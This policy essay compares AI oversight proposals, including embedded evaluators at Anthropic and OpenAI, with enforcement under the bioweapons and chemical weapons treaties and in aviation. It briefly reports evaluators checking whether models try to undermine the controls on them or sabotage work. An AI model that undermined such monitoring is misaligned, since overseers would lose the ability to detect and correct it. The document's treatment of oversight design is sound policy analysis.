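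His precedent was banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, and examiners who work there every day can notice dangerous habits before the public bears the losses. But bank examiners act for the state and have access by law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Even government examiners miss problems. In 2012 the main American regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost some $6 billion on trades in its London office.

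On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, meaning how their parts fit together. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

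Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

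These terms followed a dispute over who would control the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. One source said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

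A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

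The access at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the six-week pilot does not provide access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models outsiders have the least chance to examine. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

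Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot programs but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, includes this objection and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

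Both arrangements are small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with an AI company's internal documents. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company can end them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would make them more like bank examiners.

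### Why this does not reach a rival state

Embedded evaluators work best when the company wants them to succeed. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts. The reviewers still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and they warned that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. METR has much better access now, but it still depends on Anthropic to tell it which projects exist.

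A government hiding a forbidden project could invite evaluators to a well-run commercial laboratory and do the forbidden work elsewhere. Their favourable report would be accurate about the laboratory but misleading about what the government was doing.

Rival governments could instead exchange evaluators, but giving a Chinese team employee-like access at Anthropic would expose much of what American export controls and security rules are meant to protect. Beijing would be just as suspicious of a METR team in a Chinese laboratory. Withholding sensitive information, as Anthropic does with its architecture, is tolerable when the evaluators mostly trust the host, but rivals would suspect that each omission might be hiding something. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

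Monitoring inside willing companies could still make a later treaty easier to negotiate. METR and the others are learning which logs they need to detect misbehaviour, how many people it takes to read them and which secrets they don't need to see. Negotiators could use this experience to design managed access narrow enough for rivals to accept. Finding undeclared laboratories would still require chip accounting, intelligence and whistleblowers.

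## What happens to those who break the rules

Monitoring deters cheating only if cheaters stand to lose something. Under the BWC, any penalty depends on governments agreeing to act together, usually in the UN Security Council. In aviation, a government can act alone by refusing to let an aircraft land.

### Complaints under the BWC

Under Article V of the BWC, parties agree to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. Later review conferences added a procedure that lets any party request a formal consultative meeting, which must open within 60 days. Afterwards, as Zanders explains in *Treaties are like Roses* (2022), the meeting or any single party can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, and parties have promised to cooperate if it does.

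Parties have held only two of these meetings. At the first, in 1997, they discussed Cuba's accusation about crop pests and reached no conclusion.

Russia requested the other meeting in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that the United States and Ukraine were running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Its evidence included an American patent, American funding for the laboratories, and a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. It also said that the laboratories' collections of microbes had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine rejected all of this.

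Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, sorted the 90 countries that attended the 2022 Formal Consultative Meeting by the positions they took. Only Russia claimed that anyone had violated the treaty. Eight countries, including China, supported Russia's use of the procedure and said that it had raised questions for the United States and Ukraine to answer. Another 42 rejected the accusations, 12 took no side, and 25 left no written view. More than half of the countries entitled to attend stayed away. Delegates adopted the meeting's report by consensus, and it records that they did not agree on the outcome (BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, 2022).

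On 24 October 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council, arguing that the two countries had still not given the necessary explanations, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). No state had used Article VI before. Russia wanted a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November.

On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons*, 2022). A resolution needs nine votes in favour (Espreso, *UN Security Council rejects Russia call for biological weapons probe*, 2022), so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto.

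Several of the countries that abstained said Russia had not produced enough evidence to justify an investigation. Mexico also thought 28 days was too short for one. Norway objected that the accuser had drafted the resolution, and the United Arab Emirates said the Council had no broad agreement on what should trigger an investigation or how to run it. Adedeji Ebo, a UN disarmament official, had told the Council that Article VI gives no guidance on the type of investigation and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to carry one out.

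The Council had good reason to reject a weak complaint, but a strong one might also fail. If seven more members had backed Russia, any one of the three votes against would have been a veto, including that of the United States, the accused. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes about it, but both the accuser and the accused voted here. If Britain had brought Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat to the Council in 1989, the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation, so it is not surprising that Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev privately instead.

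The members who abstained also wanted evidence before authorising an investigation, but without inspectors, a state can rarely get that evidence unless somebody investigates. Brazil and India said the episode showed the need for a binding verification system.

If an AI treaty sent complaints to the Security Council, the United States and China could veto action on them because both are permanent members. Most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

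### Investigations without a veto

When a UN member reports a suspected chemical or biological attack, the UN Secretary-General can send experts from a list nominated by governments to investigate, without asking the Security Council. A team sent to Syria in 2013 confirmed that someone had fired rockets containing the nerve agent sarin at suburbs of Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. The Secretary-General has not yet used this mechanism for a suspected biological attack, and it does not cover the development or stockpiling of weapons.

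On 20 October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of the mechanism's rules. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that the core of these rules has not changed since 1990. A review could bring in newer scientific methods, but it could also give governments a chance to weaken one of the few procedures that no permanent member can veto.

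The Chemical Weapons Convention has the inspectors that the BWC lacks but, like the BWC, it depends on the UN Security Council for its most serious penalties. Syria joined the convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. The Security Council had decided in 2013 to impose measures if Syria did not comply, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions that Western governments proposed in 2017. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which had little visible effect.

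Syria changed course after rebels overthrew its government in December 2024. In August 2026 it destroyed 42 chemical munitions under verification, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain also accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018 and riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. Russia denies this. Britain wants the convention's inspectors to identify who was responsible in Ukraine, but Russia could veto any Security Council response.

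Western governments still used the inspectors' findings to justify their own sanctions on Syria, and the findings made it much harder for other countries to say that the facts were unclear. But each government had to decide for itself whether punishing Syria was worth the drawbacks.

### Refusing to let an aircraft land

ICAO cannot ground an airline. According to The Moscow Times (2025), it lacks regulatory power and relies on moral suasion. States impose the penalties in aviation. They control their own airspace and airports, and can turn away an aircraft whose certificates fall below ICAO's minimum standards. Turning it away protects a state's own citizens and has little downside for the state, so it has a reason to act even if no other government does.

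The United States does this through category ratings. The FAA began the programme in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The agency rates the regulator of each country whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to. Airlines from Category 1 countries face no special limits. Airlines from Category 2 countries can keep their existing flights, with extra inspections, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

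The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015, after the failed ICAO audit. This did little direct harm because Thai Airways had ended its last American route that October. Thai airlines lost more in Asia, where Japan and South Korea had stopped them from adding flights that spring, soon after the audit. Two new budget airlines, Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot, had to cancel planned services to Japan. The total damage is hard to estimate because much of it was routes that never opened. ICAO removed its red flag in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025.

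In the Thai case, states acted on the same information without making a common decision. Japan, South Korea and the United States each imposed limits at different times, while the EU examined Thailand in late 2015 and chose not to ban its airlines. Trager and colleagues describe a similar process after a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in Egypt in 2015. Britain stopped its flights to and from the resort, and other governments could take that decision into account when making their own.

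The EU has published a list of banned airlines since March 2006. The list grew from 92 airlines in the first edition to 169 by June 2025, and 142 of those were banned because the EU did not trust the regulators of the 17 countries that had certified them. A careful airline can therefore lose access to Europe because its government is careless, so it has a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

In 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister said that many of the country's pilots had dubious licences, and the EU's safety agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines. Pakistani officials put the lost revenue at nearly $150 million a year. The agency lifted the suspension in November 2024.

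An airline that breaks safety rules can also lose its cover from private insurers, whose policies usually require a valid certificate of airworthiness. Without insurance, it generally can't lease an aircraft or fly to the EU. Insurers can also act much faster than governments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cut cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism, and governments had to provide it to keep airliners flying. An AI developer can generally train and release a model without insurance.

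### When a large state refuses

Aviation's penalties do not apply to every aircraft or every state. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention exempts state aircraft from the rules, including those used by the military, customs and police, so an air force can fly badly maintained transport planes at home without risking its country's safety rating.

Large countries are also hard to exclude. The FAA has downgraded India and Mexico, but after the 737 MAX crashes nobody barred American airlines as a group, even though the FAA's failures had contributed to the accidents. Other regulators grounded the plane instead, which cost Boeing billions of dollars. Penalizing a product can work against a powerful country when penalizing the whole country would be too expensive.

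Russia is an example of a large state accepting exclusion. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions required foreign owners to take back the airliners they had leased to Russian airlines. Russia kept more than 400 of them and let its airlines re-register them in Russia. Bermuda, which had registered many of these aircraft, suspended their certificates of airworthiness because it could no longer oversee their safety. The EU added Russian airlines to its air safety list, the FAA lowered Russia's safety rating, and ICAO issued a significant safety concern.

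Russian airlines lost most of their Western routes but kept flying at home and to friendly countries, carrying more than 100 million passengers in 2024. In November 2026 Ukraine still accused Russia of operating aircraft without valid certificates, according to *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Excluding these aircraft did not make Russia comply, but it protected people outside Russia, which is the main purpose of an airline ban.

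In July 2014 a deliberate missile attack, rather than poor oversight, brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Investigators from five countries traced the launcher to a Russian army unit. In 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have created an international tribunal.

Australia and the Netherlands took the downing of Flight MH17 to ICAO in 2022. No state has a veto in ICAO's Council, which voted on 12 May 2025 that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. ICAO said the Council had never before ruled on the merits of a dispute between members. On 30 June the Council ordered Russia to negotiate reparations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*.

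By then Russia had left the proceedings. In June 2024 it said it would not recognise any Council decision, as the Russian state agency TASS reported. In September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice. Its main argument, according to the American Society of International Law, is that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict. Under Article 86 of the convention, an appeal suspends this kind of decision. Russia filed its evidence on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. If Russia loses, the Court cannot directly make it pay, as Kommersant points out in *МИД России*.

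Russia's foreign ministry also objects that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. That is a real weakness, and an AI body run by governments would share it. Still, nearly 11 years after the attack, the Council reached a finding that the Security Council could not. Russia has also lost influence at ICAO, where it fell six votes short of a Council seat in September 2025 and did not stand in November 2026.

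### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues want to give AI rules the kind of enforcement that aviation has. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws, instead of companies or models. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, it would license three things:

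- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP;
- companies that train models above a compute threshold;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

The penalty would be losing conditional market access, under which members trade freely only with places that meet the standard. Members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips and other things it needs to build AI. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, but its own courts and officials would still impose any penalties.

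Another of the proposal's models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they caution that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. They also cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This finding is encouraging, but governments may be more willing to write trade penalties into agreements they already intend to keep.

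### Whether the proposal reverses the collective-action problem

A country that punishes a violator usually harms its own interests, while every other country shares the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the job to others. This collective-action problem is one reason sanctions are often weak. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate.

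Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member earns 5 a year from AI trade with the violator and 40 from trade with the other members. Without the condition, cutting off the violator costs the member 5 and brings it only a small share of the extra safety. The condition puts the 40 at risk if the member keeps trading with the violator, so enforcing the rules is in its own interest. Governments that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to act together to change the rules.

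The result changes if the violator is a bigger market. If trade with it is worth 50, the member is better off giving up its certificate and continuing to trade. Every member that leaves also makes membership worth less to those who remain. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets might set off a cascade, after which each state would again decide for itself whether to enforce, if the regime survived at all. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start.

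The organisation would also have to withdraw the certificates of members that failed to enforce the rules. Its board might hesitate to do this to an important country, just as governments hesitate to impose sanctions. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests. The condition would be an improvement because it would make enforcement the default, but the board would still have to make the unpopular decision to withdraw a certificate.

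### Where the aviation comparison breaks down

Officials can inspect a foreign airliner when it lands, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet without any border check. Governments can still put pressure on a company that wants access to their market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, made changes and restored access about four weeks later. In January 2025, the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights.

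Goods made with the help of AI are harder still. Trager and colleagues compare the problem with certified timber, which auditors follow from the forest to the shop because it looks like any other wood, and suggest that digital markers could do something similar for AI. But a car whose engineers asked an uncertified model for advice carries no trace of the conversation. If most companies use AI somewhere in their work, a ban on all goods made with its help would cover much of world trade. A ban limited to model access and to products that contain models would be more practical.

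The larger difficulty is that the leading developers are in the largest markets. The FAA could put pressure on Thailand because the United States could easily do without Thai airlines. A group of countries that refused to certify the United States would lose the best American models and perhaps the chips needed to build their own. Trager and colleagues accept that the Security Council's permanent members have more divergent interests on AI than on nuclear power or aviation.

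Trager and colleagues propose making membership attractive to leading states. National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, so foreign inspectors would learn few secrets. The board could reserve places for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. They also suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and use trade rules to draw in others. This could work well with a middle-sized country that wants to sell AI products abroad, but it would do little to restrain the founders, who would write the standards. It also assumes that the United States wants to be a founder, but the Trump administration rejects international regulation.

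The proposal excludes military AI, which leaves a more dangerous gap than aviation's exemption for state aircraft. A badly maintained military transport mostly endangers its crew and the people below it, while a military model could cause harm in other countries. Trager and colleagues reply that military agreements will take longer and waiting for them would leave civilian AI unregulated. The organisation could also keep a register of AI chips, which might help with later military agreements.

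Trade law is another possible obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid countries from discriminating between trading partners, but Trager and colleagues argue that the ban would fit within the exceptions for protecting life, health and essential security. A country defending the ban might have to show that it contributed to an important aim and that no reasonably available alternative would restrict trade less. Trager and colleagues expect the ban to pass this test if it follows an agreed international standard and reduces the risk.

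That is plausible for a ban on an unsafe model, but less clear for a ban on an ordinary product because of how it was designed, since trade lawyers disagree about rules on production methods. A ruling might not settle the matter either, because a country that loses a case can now often prevent a final decision by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

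### Chip controls and the EU's powers

Parts of this enforcement system already exist. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. These controls limit access to hardware that AI developers need, and they have made it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models. However, smugglers have brought some restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad.

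An aviation ban gives a country a reason to adopt safety rules, but American export controls on chips give China none. Thailand knew which faults it had to correct to recover its aviation safety rating. A Chinese developer cannot get American chips by passing a safety test, because the controls exist to slow China's military and technological progress. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, which will weaken the controls over time.

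The American government has also treated chips as a bargaining tool. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Trager and colleagues would instead withhold chips from countries that regulate AI too little. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than it had been allowed to sell there, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

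The EU's powers are closer to those of aviation regulators. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

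An order to withdraw an AI model from sale would resemble the grounding of the 737 MAX. One regulator with a large market could issue it without condemning the developer's whole country, and the developer could get the model back on sale by correcting the fault. The European Commission would therefore not need American approval to issue an order, although the US government could retaliate. Other governments could study the Commission's reasons and decide whether to follow.

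The EU can use this power only while developers want customers there. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some models in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable, and a developer under investigation could also leave. An order would also do little about weights people had already downloaded, or about a model a company used only in its own laboratories outside the EU.

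## Why companies support or resist oversight

Governments can enforce rules more easily when the regulated companies want them to work. Companies know their products better than inspectors do, and their lobbyists can help pass or block a treaty in a national parliament.

Oversight can be good for business. Customers are more willing to trust a product that someone independent has checked, and a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than a different set in each country. Binding rules can stop a careless rival from undercutting everyone else or causing an accident that discredits the whole industry. A company that followed the rules may also owe less if it is sued. The drawbacks are that inspectors may learn trade secrets, approvals delay products, and compliance takes staff and money. When the American chemical and drug industries both faced the prospect of international weapons inspections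 in the 1990s, the chemical industry supported them and the drug industry largely opposed them.

### The drug industry and the bioweapons protocol

PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, said it supported the BWC. It could accept limited declarations of relevant sites, and it could accept an investigation of a suspected violation if governments first voted for it and the inspected company decided which information was secret. It would not accept routine or random visits to plants not suspected of a violation.

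Drug companies were used to inspectors, since the US Food and Drug Administration visits their plants regularly. But those inspectors are officials who must obey US secrecy law, whereas an international team might include people from countries with competing drug industries. Companies also feared losing their production strains, and thought the public would see a visit by weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt.

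Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and several other countries held trial visits at vaccine plants and other biological sites in the 1990s. They generally reported that visitors could check a site's work without learning commercial secrets. But the hosts had volunteered and had no weapons to hide, so the trials were a better test of whether visits could protect secrets than of whether they could detect violations. PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade group, continued to oppose routine visits.

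PhRMA's opposition cannot by itself explain the American decision to reject the protocol in 2001, though it left officials who wanted the protocol with no powerful industry on their side. The American negotiator cited commercial secrecy as one reason, but he also argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work, and neither of those objections depended on the drug industry. By then the draft already met some of the industry's demands, including that hosts have a large say over what visitors saw. European and Japanese trade bodies had taken much the same position as PhRMA in a joint statement in 2000, yet European governments were mostly willing to go ahead.

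### Why the chemical industry helped

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's counterpart to PhRMA, spent years advising the diplomats who wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1989 industry representatives met officials from dozens of governments in Canberra and endorsed a ban on chemical weapons. The same year, the United States held its first trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, in West Virginia, and other governments held many more. The trials taught companies what inspectors would want to see and negotiators which demands would disrupt production or reveal how a product was made.

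The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidential information. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements and may ask only for the information they need. For plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals, the host government and the inspectorate usually agree in advance on which areas and records the inspectors will see. If a company's secrets leak, its government can take the dispute to a special commission.

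Chemical companies also had more to lose by opposing a ban on chemical weapons, because their industry already had a bad reputation. Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for poison gas in the 1980s, and a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984.

Countries that stayed outside the convention would also lose trade. From April 2000, members could no longer trade certain chemicals with non-members, including some with ordinary uses in inks and plastics. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied senators to ratify. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect. That was seven votes more than the required two-thirds majority, so the industry's support may have mattered, although the Clinton administration also made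 concessions to sceptical senators.

The draft BWC protocol had no comparable ban on trade with outsiders. If the United States refused to join, an American drug company would avoid the visits and lose few sales.

### Why airlines accept strict rules

American aviation companies lobbied for the 1926 law that introduced federal licences because they doubted that the public would fly in large numbers until the government made flying safer. Airlines still have that reason to support oversight. A crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from others, and regulators may ground every aircraft of the same type, as they did with the 737 MAX. Competitors may pick up some of the lost business, but no airline can be sure that it will gain.

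A strict regulator at home also helps companies abroad. A manufacturer can sell an aircraft more easily if foreign regulators trust the authority that certified it, and Thailand's airlines lost routes when other governments stopped trusting the Thai regulator.

Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable for proven damages for each passenger killed or injured in an accident on an international flight, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit that is now 151,880 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or about $200,000. For damages above that amount, the airline can avoid paying only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Families avoid a long dispute over fault for the first part of their claim, and insurers can estimate what a crash will cost. The convention does not protect manufacturers, which families can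 sue under national law.

Airlines also run their own audits. In 2003 their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), started a safety audit that airlines must now pass to be members. Airlines that sell seats on partners' flights can rely on the shared results, which saves money they might otherwise have spent inspecting each partner themselves. IATA reports that airlines on the audit's register have fewer accidents per flight than others, though careful airlines are also more likely to sign up.

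The aviation industry is less supportive of rules that cost money without protecting paying passengers. When the FAA tightened the limits on pilots' working hours in 2011, it exempted cargo airlines, which had objected to the cost. Tired cargo pilots can still endanger people on the ground, but those people are not the airlines' customers.

### What AI companies supported in 2026

American oversight of frontier AI previously relied mostly on promises. In 2023, seven companies agreed with the Biden administration to test their models before release and allow some outside scrutiny. But Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that in 2025 Anthropic's CEO,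 Amodei, argued that companies' incentive to be open might change as models became more powerful, so the law might have to require openness. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found empirical evidence that AI research was moving rapidly towards full automation, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up progress in capabilities. Employees have some power over their companies because experienced AI researchers are scarce. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity, and within days the heads of several rival companies said development should slow down,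 as ABC News reported.

Amodei had already published his plan for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and talks with China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump refused to slow development. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expects to outdo the industrial revolution.

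That same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including safeguards against unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
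- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

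The accord fills part of the gap left in 2023 by requiring each company to hire an outside auditor. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass after very different tests. IATA's audit is also an industry programme, but it holds every airline to one published standard, and an airline that fails can lose its membership.

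For two months the signatories had no public timetable. On 3 December officials met the six companies and set one, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let in outside evaluators, but as of early December there was little other evidence of whether the accord had changed anyone's behaviour.

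### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law on frontier AI. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in most detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents.
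- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or a licensed third party would carry these out. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them employee-like access.
- **A waiting period.** Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
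- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safety and security.

The principles go further than Anthropic's June framework, whose penalties mainly concerned deployment. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws on many subjects, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they obey the rules. Many industries lobby against both positions.

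NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he argued for binding rules by citing aviation and pharmaceuticals, industries where a single company that breaks the rules can endanger the public even if most companies are careful.

Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow a weaker version of the plan. It is testing a 14-day waiting period, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continue. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is roughly 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead.

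Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution, because Amodei also described in the same essay how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy, and shares in several software companies fell.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, and it says its pause in September hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the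 scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. The scores OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

### The capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation to serve itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei probably believes what he writes but argues that his September proposals would all benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would bear most of the cost of changing. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market debut.

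Karpf is just as doubtful about the evaluators, who, unlike bank supervisors, would not be backed by the threat of heavy government fines. He argues that evaluators who work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually want to join them, and that if Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators equally well, they will depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

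Capture can also happen when compliance costs every company the same amount. In a hypothetical example, audits and paperwork that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at one with $500 million. Anthropic's June framework would spare most start-ups because it covers only large developers, but the cost would still be a much heavier burden for a company just over the threshold than for Anthropic.

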